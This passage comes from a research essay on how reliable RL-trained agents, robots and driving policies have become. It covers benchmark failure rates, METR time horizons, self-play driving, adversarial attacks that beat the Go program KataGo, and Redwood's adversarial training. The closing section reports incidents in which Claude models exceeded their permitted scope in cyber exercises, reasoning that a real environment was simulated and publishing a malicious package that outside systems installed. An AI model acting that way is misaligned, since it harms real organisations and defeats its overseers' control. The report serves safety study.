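The trend also cannot show what RL contributed, because developers change the model's size, its data, the tools around it and the amount of RL between releases, and they publish little about any of these. The closest available comparison is between reasoning models, which developers train with RL to work through a problem at length, and other models. Reasoning models were generally more reliable, but their reliability improved more slowly than their accuracy. They also use more computation on each answer, which could account for some of their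 greater reliability. Rabanser and colleagues could switch off random sampling only for the other models, which may have made the reasoning models look less consistent than they are.

### How often do current agents succeed every time?

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, GPT-6 Astra passed all 20 attempts on 46.9% of office tasks. Newer results on scientific programming are higher. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, asked models to write programs for finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how structures bend and vibrate. There were 17 tasks with five attempts at each:

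| Configuration | At least one of three succeeds | All three succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, without running its code | 90.6% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, able to run and revise its code | 96.5% | 77.1% |
| Separate coder and tester agents | 97.6% | 88.8% |

No single agent got all three attempts right more than 78.8% of the time.

There were so few tasks and attempts that the figures for Claude Opus 5 with revision fit only one pattern: it passed 13 tasks on all five attempts, and the other four on three, two, two and one. It therefore failed 12 of 85 attempts, or 14%. It passed every task at least once, so all its observed failures were on tasks it could do. A majority vote would still be the wrong remedy for three of those four tasks, because the model passed them less than half the time.

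The pair of agents passed 15 of 17 tasks on all five attempts, one task on three attempts and one on a single attempt, for six failures in 85 attempts (7%). The separate tester adds a check at run time, so this result does not count as RL alone.

Hamdi and colleagues also examined 249 runs in which agents finished their work but submitted wrong programs. In 73.1% of these runs, the agent's own tests covered too little. In 28.5%, the tests contained the same error as the program, so the agent confirmed its own misunderstanding.

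Results on messier work are harder to express as a rate. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch's index of general capability.

### Time horizons

For each model, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to how long a task takes a skilled person, then reports where the curve crosses 50% and 80%. The table gives three of its estimates:

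| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55 minutes | 20 minutes | 2.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 13.8 |

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives those for GPT-5. METR published the estimate for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, using a larger set of tasks than for the other two models, so part of the change in the ratio may come from the different task set.

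Estimates of the longest horizons are very uncertain. After METR corrected an error in its method, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that systematic errors in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would hardly affect the rate of growth.

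By May 2026 METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. It has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues present the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress remains exponential on some tasks, but models are weaker where success takes judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, for example, its staff found none of the designs useful. This uneven progress is roughly what one would expect if RL has driven much of it, since RL works best where a program can check the answer.

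A 50% horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work unattended, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent's chance of success on a particular task at the horizon can also be far from 50%. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

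### From 80% to 99.9%

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. The set that METR introduced in January 2026 had 228 tasks, so three faulty ones would have made up more than 1% of it. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow about as fast as the ones it reports, but that does not show how long they are now.

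The answer depends on how risk accumulates during a task. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Success then decays with task length like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon $T_{50}$ is its half-life:

$$p(t)=2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

The curve that METR fits has a second parameter, $b$, for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

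$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/T_{50})^{b}},\qquad b=\frac{\ln 4}{\ln(T_{50}/T_{80})}.$$

Both curves describe moderate success rates reasonably well, but they give very different answers at high reliability:

| | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, constant risk | 2 minutes | 12 seconds |
| GPT-5, METR's type of curve | 29 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6, constant risk | 13 minutes | 75 seconds |
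| Claude Opus 4.6, METR's type of curve | 9 seconds | 0.1 seconds |

METR's type of curve gives Opus 4.6 a shorter 99% horizon than GPT-5, although Opus 4.6 has much longer 50% and 80% horizons. The newer model is unlikely to be worse at very simple tasks. More likely, a curve fitted mainly to tasks that take minutes or hours does not apply to tasks that take a few seconds, and one or two faulty short tasks can flatten the curve. METR's reluctance to publish 99% horizons seems right.

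The gap between the curves is still a useful measure of how much we don't know. METR's long-run doubling time is 196 days. If the 99.9% horizon grows at the same pace, it will reach an hour three years after the release of Opus 4.6 under constant risk, and eight years after it under the other curve. With the recent doubling time of four months that Newsroom America reports, it will take about two and five years, respectively.

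### Is the risk of failure constant?

If the risk of failure per minute were constant, every model's 50% horizon would be 3.1 times its 80% horizon. The ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to that, but the ratios for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 were much higher. For those two models, an extra minute adds less risk to a long task than to a short one. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* describes the trend across models as noisy. Across companies, it became statistically significant only with Claude Opus 4.5.

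The average risk of failure per minute can fall as tasks get longer even if an agent gets no safer as it works. If half of all tasks carry a risk of 2% per minute and half carry 0.1%, the average on short tasks is about 1% per minute. Among tasks of 100 minutes, the agent fails most of the hard ones, so its successes are mainly on easy ones, and each further minute cuts the success rate by only about 0.35%. The average has fallen by two thirds, though the risk in each kind of task is constant. GPT-5 always passed some tasks and never passed others, which suggests that much of the observed decline comes from differences between tasks.

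The shape of METR's curve is also open to dispute. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data with new statistical models, one of which predicts success better overall than the type of curve METR uses.

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) found that the effect of task length depends on the type of work. The study ran ten open models on 396 tasks, giving partial credit for unfinished work. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on tasks of up to five minutes to 0.44 on tasks of two hours or more. In document processing, the score fell only slightly, from 0.74 to 0.71.

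An agent can also become more likely to fail as a run continues. Khanal and colleagues argue that a confused agent tends to stay confused, and they found that up to 19% of runs by some of the strongest models broke down into disorganised tool use. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which models that answered without reasoning first were more likely to make errors after earlier ones, even though the researchers had given them the plan and the necessary knowledge. A Qwen3 model that reasoned before each turn was still fairly accurate at turn 100.

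That difference fits Zhu and colleagues' results, in which RL helped after mistakes and late in a run. RL may make the risk of failure rise less over a long task by preventing one error from causing the next. That would lengthen the 50% horizon considerably but do little for the 99.9% horizon, because an agent that has to succeed 999 times in 1,000 can hardly ever make a first error unless it can always undo it.

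### How far is this from 99.9%?

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan propose a range of reliability levels for high-stakes autonomous work, starting at 99.9%. Claude Opus 5 failed 14% of its attempts at the engineering programs, so it would have to cut its failure rate by a factor of about 140 to reach 99.9%. The pair of coder and tester agents would have to cut its failure rate by a factor of about 70.

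Some apparent failures come from errors in the test. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers in the key or ambiguous instructions. On the 26 clean tasks, all the models were more accurate and most had better-calibrated confidence. Their consistency did not reliably improve, which makes sense because an agent that a faulty key marks wrong on all five attempts at a task still counts as perfectly consistent.

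The figure of 24 in 50 is the share of tasks that were flawed. The share of failures caused by flaws may be quite different, since an agent can pass a flawed task or fail one through its own mistakes. The office tasks give a rough upper limit on how many failures were due to impossible tasks. Kimi-K3 passed all but 31 of the 507 tasks at least once, so if those passes were genuine, at most 31 tasks were impossible. Those 31 could account for at most about 15% of GPT-6 Astra's failed attempts, and leaving them out would raise its success rate from 58% to at most 62%. Tests that sometimes reject correct work could account for more failures, but faulty grading is clearly not the main reason these agents fall short of 99.9%.

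The choice of tasks could make more difference. Researchers build tests from tasks that current models often fail, because a test that every model passes can't rank them. Once models pass nearly everything, as happened with METR's software tasks, researchers add harder ones. So a model with an 86% success rate on engineering programs could already fail less than one in 1,000 routine tasks, such as refunds, but researchers can't measure that with five attempts at each of 17 difficult tasks.

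## How reliable have robots and vehicles trained by reinforcement learning become?

Researchers have reported much lower failure rates for robots and driving policies trained by RL than for language-model agents. Driving and robotics are favourable cases for RL because a collision or a dropped cup is easy to detect and a policy can repeat the same task thousands or even billions of times in training.

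### Learning to drive in simulation

In self-play, a policy learns by interacting with copies of itself. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy trained this way at Apple in a simulator called Gigaflow, without any recordings of human drivers. The simulated cars covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of continuous driving. Training took less than ten days on one machine with eight GPUs and cost less than $8,000, or under $5 per million km.

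Each car earns reward for reaching waypoints, staying in its lane and making progress. It loses reward for collisions, leaving the road, crossing a stop line at a red light, reversing and harsh acceleration. The penalty for a collision at $v$ metres per second is $\alpha+0.1v$, where $\alpha$ ranges from 0 to 3 across cars. Some simulated drivers are therefore cautious and others reckless, and the policy can't observe which kind it is facing. Up to 5% of cars are also occasionally blind to other vehicles, and up to 10% brake at random.

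These bad drivers keep dangerous situations common even as the policy improves. Most driving is still uneventful, so the researchers discarded the recorded steps that would hardly have changed the policy, about 80% of the total. This more than doubled training speed, because new experience takes very little compute to generate in Gigaflow.

### Three million kilometres between incidents

In a long test, the trained policy drove for an average of 17.5 years, or just over 3 million km, between incidents, defined as any collision or departure from the road. That is about $6.5\times10^{-6}$ incidents per hour of driving, or one in 8 billion decisions. The rate per decision is within a factor of five of the imaginary agent's strictest limit, one failure in 36.5 billion actions. But most of those decisions are tiny adjustments that could hardly cause a crash, so the hourly rate is more informative.

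The test conditions were also favourable. All 50 cars in each simulated world ran the same policy, set to drive cautiously. The researchers removed the random disturbances to the cars' movements and added a small safety margin by making each car seem 10 cm larger on every side. The policy received other vehicles' positions and speeds directly, so it didn't have to detect them in camera images. According to *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), all earlier self-play results in driving relied on such simplified inputs.

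The policy did much worse among other kinds of drivers. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 eight-second scenarios from Waymax, a benchmark that uses recordings of real streets, with the other cars following a simple rule-based model. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all the collisions and judged that only five were avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, another car made a crash unavoidable, or the scenario began with a collision already under way.

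The scenarios total 98 hours, so five collisions is about one every 20 hours. In self-play, the policy went about 153,000 hours between incidents of any kind. Five collisions is a small sample, and the scenarios are probably harder than typical driving because they include difficult merges and turns across traffic. Still, a gap of almost 8,000 times suggests that the self-play figure depends heavily on the policy sharing the road with cautious copies of itself.

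On Waymax, Gigaflow collided in 0.43% of scenarios, compared with 4.59% for a policy that the benchmark's developers trained to imitate human drivers. Even replaying the human drivers' recorded paths produced collisions in 0.61% of scenarios, so Gigaflow's figure may be close to the lowest this benchmark allows. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because the two policies differ in other ways. DQN, an older RL method that the benchmark's developers tested, collided in 6.50% of scenarios, more often than the imitation policy. So RL doesn't automatically beat imitation, and Gigaflow's enormous amount of practice was probably essential.

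Such low failure rates also required a nearly flawless simulator. Once the policy rarely made mistakes, extremely rare simulator bugs accounted for most of the remaining incidents. For example, some maps had gaps in the road less than a millimetre wide, and the simulator counted a car on one of these gaps as off the road. The researchers repeatedly trained policies, watched videos of the incidents and fixed the bugs they found. Each round of fixes improved both training and benchmark results. Because the simulator determined what counted as a failure, its repeated errors had to become about as rare as the policy's.

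### A less successful attempt

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to deploy a car. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. One policy trained on 630 years of driving and collided in 4.32% of Waymax scenarios. The other, with a different architecture, trained on 57 years and collided in 2.20%. The researchers consider these collision rates too high for real roads. Their results show that self-play alone doesn't guarantee a reliable driver, but they don't refute the Gigaflow result, because the networks were smaller and had much less training.

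Some of the failures came from the reward. The simulator penalised a car for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lanes entering the junction, so the second policy sometimes swerved into the oncoming lane to get around it. These swerves accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues reviewed. Most of the rest came from a difference between the simulator's rule and the benchmark's.

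The reward also included nothing about giving way to pedestrians. The policy yielded to 85% of pedestrians who were already crossing, but to only 39% of those waiting at the kerb. In 63 tests where two cars met at a junction and one had a stop line, they never collided, but the car with right of way yielded 59% of the time. Copies of a policy can avoid each other by following a convention that would confuse a human driver. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a key limitation of pure self-play. Some game-playing systems trained by self-play have a related weakness, losing to opponents who play unusually.

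The size of the collision penalty also affected how cars drove in the experiment. Sisask and colleagues gave each car a random penalty and included it in the policy's input. In 49% of collisions, at least one car had a penalty in the lowest tenth of the range, compared with the roughly 19% expected if penalties made no difference.

### Robots that practise with real objects

Robots can avoid the gap between simulation and reality by practising on real hardware, but each attempt then takes real time. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RL-100*, trained robot arms on eight tasks, including pouring, folding towels and assembling boxes. They first trained each policy to imitate a person operating the robot by remote control. They then used offline RL, which learns from batches of recorded attempts, and finished with a short period of online RL, in which the robot learned from fresh attempts. The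 table shows how many trials failed at each stage:

| Task | After imitation | After offline RL | After online RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pouring | 26 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Box folding | 26 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Unscrewing a nut | 15 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Removing a juiced orange | 12 of 50 | 7 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| All eight tasks | 129 of 400 (32%) | 33 of 400 (8%) | 0 of 450 |

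The imitation column shows the better of two imitation methods. Lei and colleagues also ran 550 trials with a faster version of the policies, bringing the overall total to 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials. They left one task out of the faster trials because the policy was prone to sudden jumps when removing the orange, which they considered unsafe.

The 1,000 trials cover 15 combinations of task and policy version, most tested only 50 times. The longest run was 250 successful towel folds, and even that can't rule out a failure rate of 1%. A juice-making robot also served customers in a shopping mall for about seven hours without a failure.

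People helped throughout training. They gave 804 demonstrations, which took 12.5 hours, and pressed a key to reward each success on seven of the eight tasks. The robots made about 7,000 practice attempts in 85 hours, and people had to reset the equipment and stop unsafe attempts. The policies need none of this help once deployed, so the result still counts as RL alone.

The policies were less reliable when the task changed. Across six changes they had not practised, the robots succeeded 90% of the time on average. They succeeded 90% of the time when pouring water instead of nuts and 80% when folding a towel of a new shape. After one to three hours of extra training, a robot pouring into a new container still succeeded only 60% of the time.

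### One model for many tasks

Lei and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task. The robotics company Physical Intelligence started from a general model that controls many kinds of robot from camera images and written instructions. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's robots then practised making espresso, assembling boxes and folding laundry.

On the two hardest tasks, espresso and varied laundry, practice roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled the number of successes per hour. Before this practice, the model had already learned from demonstrations and an earlier round of offline RL. Experts also took over during some attempts to correct the robot, and the model learned to copy those corrections, so the improvement can't all be credited to RL. After training, success rates were above 90% on every task except varied laundry.

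In two experiments, the robot practiced without corrections. In one, it folded T-shirts and shorts. The first round of practice raised its success rate above 90%, and the second mainly made it faster. In the other, it had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. This is a clear advantage of RL, because voting among copies of the earlier policy would probably not have fixed such a frequent mistake. But the remaining 3% failure rate is still 30 times the 0.1% needed for 99.9% reliability.

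Physical Intelligence also had a robot make espresso for 13 hours straight. This is good evidence of endurance, but at the measured success rates, the robot probably failed to make some of the drinks. Here too, a person had to judge the practice attempts and reset the equipment.

### Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has the best safety record to set beside these experiments. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The table compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities:

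| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

In the last row, Waymo's cars had about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. It adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and also adjusts the human injury figure for crashes that nobody reports to the police. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% less common than for human drivers, but rear-end ones were only 48% less common.

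An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller difference. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives the reductions by city: 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. Waymo's own figures for injury crashes show its largest reduction, 90%, in San Francisco. The size of the reduction depends on which crashes are counted and which human drivers are used for comparison, but Waymo had a lower crash rate in both analyses in every city they share.

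Waymo's cars averaged 1.5 million miles (2.4 million km) between injury crashes, and Gigaflow's averaged 3 million km between incidents, but these figures measure very different things. Gigaflow's figure includes every scrape, but its cars had no rain, glare or impatient human drivers to deal with.

Waymo's low crash rate also isn't evidence about RL alone, because it reflects the company's other safety measures as well as its driving software. In 2023, Lu and colleagues from Waymo and Google published a driving method that combines imitation of people with RL, but the crash data can't show what either technique contributes to Waymo's cars. The cars have backup systems for steering, braking and computing, and they can request guidance from remote staff in unusual situations. Waymo (2023) describes testing its software on reconstructions of fatal crashes and on situations that require it to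 avoid a collision. To decide whether the system is ready for the road, Waymo uses a broader safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough.

### What the successes have in common

In the RL experiments, a person or an automated system could determine within seconds or minutes whether an attempt had succeeded. The tasks were narrow, and failures during practice did little damage. A simulated crash injures nobody, and a person can put a badly folded towel back in its starting position.

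The time needed for practice limits how rare failures can become. In Lei and colleagues' online training, an attempt took about 47 seconds on average. If a policy fails once in 1,000 attempts, a robot needs about 13 hours of practice to produce one failure it can learn from. At one failure in a million, it needs about a year and a half of nonstop practice. Gigaflow simulates 42 years of driving every hour, so it could keep learning from mistakes that a real car would hardly ever make.

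Many high-stakes uses lack these advantages. A treatment for a chronic illness may take years to succeed or fail, and doctors can't let a policy learn by making grave errors on patients. Power-grid operators can simulate ordinary faults, but their simulator may leave out the unusual combination of faults that causes a blackout. Experts may disagree about whether advice to a government was good even after they see the results.

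The hypothetical agent that manages customers' accounts falls in between. Developers can let it wreck a million copies of the company's database and check the results automatically. That makes practice almost as easy as in Gigaflow, but the agent can only practise on hazards that the copies contain.

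## What happens on inputs that training did not cover?

RL adjusts a policy using its rollouts, so the reward directly shapes behaviour only in the situations those rollouts reached. In other situations, the policy's behaviour depends on how its training generalises. An agent that has learned to handle thousands of refunds will probably cope with a slightly unusual one, and behaviour outside the training situations is often sensible in this way, but training does not guarantee it.

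Christiano has pointed out that a model trained to do well on average can behave arbitrarily badly once its inputs change, and also on a small part of the inputs it met in training. If a fraction $q$ of inputs are of some rare kind, the overall failure rate is

$$\varepsilon=(1-q)\,\varepsilon_{\text{common}}+q\,\varepsilon_{\text{rare}}.$$

Suppose the imaginary agent always wipes mislabelled databases, but only one training task in a million involves one. Those failures add one in a million to its failure rate. Then the company moves to a new storage system, the move scrambles some labels, and one task in 1,000 involves a mislabelled database. The agent now fails on at least one task in 1,000, though its weights haven't changed. Researchers call this distribution shift, which means that the inputs in use, or their proportions, differ from those in training. An attacker who knows about the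 weakness can raise $q$, the share of tasks with the bad input, to 1 by sending that input every time.

### How a weak player beats a superhuman Go program

The clearest case in RL comes from the board game Go, in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. The open-source program KataGo learned by self-play and plays far better than any human. Before each move it searches possible continuations. Its developers measure this search in "visits", and about 64 per move are enough for superhuman play.

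*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program that researchers trained solely to beat a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. It won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search visits per move, yet it loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe until the attacker captures it. Human experts have since used the same trick.

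An attack on the Go program KataGo by the research group FAR.AI took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and the researchers could still exploit the program at 10 million visits per move. The group's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) explains that they chose Go because they expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit. These programs are built to withstand an opponent, and their search finds the best move if it runs for long enough.

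The likely cause is self-play. A program that plays only against an equally strong opponent with the same strategy may rarely encounter the positions where that strategy fails.

### Three attempts at a repair

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tests three defences. Two are forms of adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that make a system fail and then training the system on them.

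In December 2022, KataGo's developer began training it on hand-made positions with dangerous rings. At first, 0.08% of self-play games started from these positions, and later a few tenths of a percent did. Tseng and colleagues then ran nine rounds of training in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker and the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. Finally, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's network design.

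The table shows the share of games that the attacker won:

| Defence | Attacks known beforehand | Newly trained attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97% at 4,096 visits |
| Hand-made positions | 0% | 92%, and 56% against a later version at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few percent | 81% at 512 visits; another attack won 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

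Each program could handle the attacks it had practised against but lost to new ones. Finding a new attack often took little compute. The one that won 81% of games took less than 5% of the compute spent on the program it defeated. Most of the new attacks still used rings, with a different size or different stones inside. A human who has learned to handle one ring can handle the others, but the networks apparently never learned the general idea. One attack was of a different kind. KataGo gave away two stones for nothing, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. That attack won 91% of games at 512 visits.

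Training against the known weakness didn't fully remove it either. In the arms race, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the latest attacker but rarely reached 100%, even though the attacker's strategy was weak and highly repetitive. So even on a hazard that made up 18% of its training games, KataGo usually fell short of the reliability that high-stakes uses need.

The defences did make attacks harder. The attack that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and further training didn't help it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* had suggested that far more adversarial training might make exploiting KataGo take too much compute to be practical. The obstacle is that such training requires finding attacks, and in the arms race this took 18 times as much compute as learning to defend against them.

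These attackers also had a big advantage because they could play as many games as they liked against a fixed version of KataGo. The weakness hardly affects KataGo's record against ordinary players. An agent that issues refunds is at greater risk than a Go program that only plays hobbyists, because some of its customers would profit from finding its mistakes.

FAR.AI's essay, written before these repairs failed, estimated a 20% chance that the general problem would be solved before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it would be solved later, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. The essay defined "solved" to mean only that nobody could in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe.

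### Redwood Research's hunt for injuries

In 2022 Redwood Research used adversarial training to try for very high reliability on a much simpler task, adding one sentence to three sentences of a story. This was the experiment Ziegler described, in which a classifier filtered out sentences that described injuries.

About 2.5% of the continuations in the original data contained an injury. The team set its classifier to reject more than half of all proposed continuations, which cut the estimated injury rate to 0.003% before any adversarial training. This reduced quality very little, since raters preferred the unfiltered sentences only about 51% of the time.

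At that rate, finding one failure by random sampling would have required labelling about 30,000 sentences and cost around $10,000. The team instead paid people to write passages describing injuries that the classifier would miss. A tool showed them which words most affected the classifier's output and suggested replacements. With its help, they found a failure every 13 minutes, for about $8 each.

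The team then trained the classifier on several thousand of these passages. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* reports that the time needed to find a failure doubled to 26 minutes with the tool and tripled without it. The failure rate on random samples fell from 0.003% to 0.002%, which is well within the margin of error. So the final classifier let through about one injury in 50,000 ordinary continuations, but a person using the tool could still find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day.

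Redwood first presented the project as progress, then added a note that the tone had been too positive for such weak results. One reader had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude and objected that a person could still find failures almost as easily as before. A team member agreed that there was a long way to go, but said that 4,900 examples were not many for a model of that size and expected larger models to learn more from each one. The gap between $10,000 and $8 also overstated the tool's effect. People who set out to find failures are much faster than random sampling even without the tool, and a follow-up experiment found that the tool only doubled their speed.

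The team had also considered using RL alone, training the story-writing model so that it would need no filter. They decided this would require new RL algorithms designed for high reliability. It seemed easier to reach 99.9% reliability with ordinary RL and build the classifier into the same network, where it would reject about one sentence in 1,000 and add roughly 0.1% to the compute needed. Redwood later said it no longer fully stood by this part of its analysis. But if the estimate is even roughly right, removing the filter would save very little compute once RL has made failures uncommon.

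Researchers have since tried to automate the attacker, as Tseng and colleagues did in Go. Another approach is latent adversarial training, in which developers disturb the network's internal activity instead of searching for an input that would cause the same disturbance. Tseng and colleagues suggest it could cover many more attacks, but they didn't test it.

### New wording and new tools

Inputs usually change without an attacker being involved. Companies rename their tools, suppliers add new ones, and customers misspell their requests. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, explain why ordinary training leaves agents vulnerable to such changes. If the tools never change during training, an agent that reads their descriptions and an agent that chooses them by familiar names make the same calls and earn the same reward, so training does not favour the agent that reads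 the descriptions.

Performance can drop sharply on inputs that training did not cover. One shopping agent, trained on example runs, could use only two commands, "search" and "click". When researchers renamed them "find" and "press", its average score fell from 78.9 to 5.5.

Tajdini and colleagues tested whether RL has the same problem. They used GRPO to train two small models to call software functions, then tested them on 2,501 requests with 13 kinds of change that training had not included. Some tests added typing errors or lookalike tools. Others added a cheaper or faster equivalent of the right tool under a new name, so that the familiar name now belonged to the worse option. The table shows the share of correct calls for the 3-billion-parameter model:

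| Training | No change | Typos or lookalike tools | Better tool added, user asks for it | Better tool added, no preference stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 59.9% | 24.2% | 17.7% |
| Ordinary RL | 73.3% | 71.6% | 29.3% | 20.9% |
| RL with varied tools | 74.0% | 71.5% | 51.5% | 39.6% |
| The same, with a consistency term | 74.9% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 42.3% |

Ordinary RL raised accuracy everywhere, but the average loss from a change grew from 29.8 to 32.7 percentage points. All of that growth came from the tests with a better tool. With typos and lookalikes, the loss shrank from 3.8 points to 1.7. RL therefore made this model less sensitive to superficial changes and more dependent on familiar names. (The last column is open to dispute, because a user who states no preference may not mind which tool the agent picks.)

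A loss of 1.7 percentage points is small for an agent that is right 73% of the time, but it would be 17 times the total failure rate allowed for an agent that has to be right 99.9% of the time. Models also called functions less accurately after researchers rephrased the request, according to earlier studies cited by Tajdini and colleagues.

Their remedy has three parts. They replace every tool's name with a neutral label such as "function_01", both in training and in use. They pair each training task with an altered copy, in which the tools have new labels, a new order and inferior duplicates. Then they penalise the policy for choosing differently in the two versions:

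$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda_1\,\text{KL}_{\text{rescore}}+\lambda_2\,\text{KL}_{\text{rollout}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the usual RL loss, and each KL term measures how much the policy's probabilities for equivalent tools differ. The rescoring term keeps the agent's reasoning fixed and changes only the labels. The rollout term has the agent reason from scratch about the altered tools and compares the average choices. The consistency terms add to the loss, not the reward, so an agent can't earn reward by being consistently wrong.

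The labels produced most of the improvement. When the user asked for the better tool, the labels raised the ordinary RL model's accuracy from 29.3% to 46.0% with no further training. Varied tools added 5.5 points and the consistency terms added 2.1. With the 4-billion-parameter model, a change lowered the score by an average of 4.2 points, compared with 8.4 under ordinary RL.

Each result comes from only one training run, and the method still depends on a program that relabels the tools in use. On longer customer-service tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary RL and the original names scored higher in every condition, although changes lowered its score more. But this is one of the few experiments to test RL on changes deliberately left out of training, and it shows that training can improve performance on them.

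### Recklessness in a situation nobody had tested

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

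Anthropic identified two faults. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm in order to finish a task. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic reran the model from various points in the record with edited evidence. Stronger evidence that its surroundings were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

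Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It identified its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Anthropic had already reported milder forms of both faults in its models, but its pre-release tests did not reveal misconduct this severe. The tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that showed signs of being both simulated and real and could not be solved within the permitted systems. Anthropic has since added such a test and thinks other gaps probably remain.

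Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for further cases and found nothing else as severe. The four incidents took place over seven runs, or about one run in 69 million. The scan covered many models and a great deal of harmless work, so this isn't the failure rate of any single model. When Anthropic recreated a misconfigured exercise in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. No one could have predicted this behavior from the overall rate.

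The configuration error doesn't explain every case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

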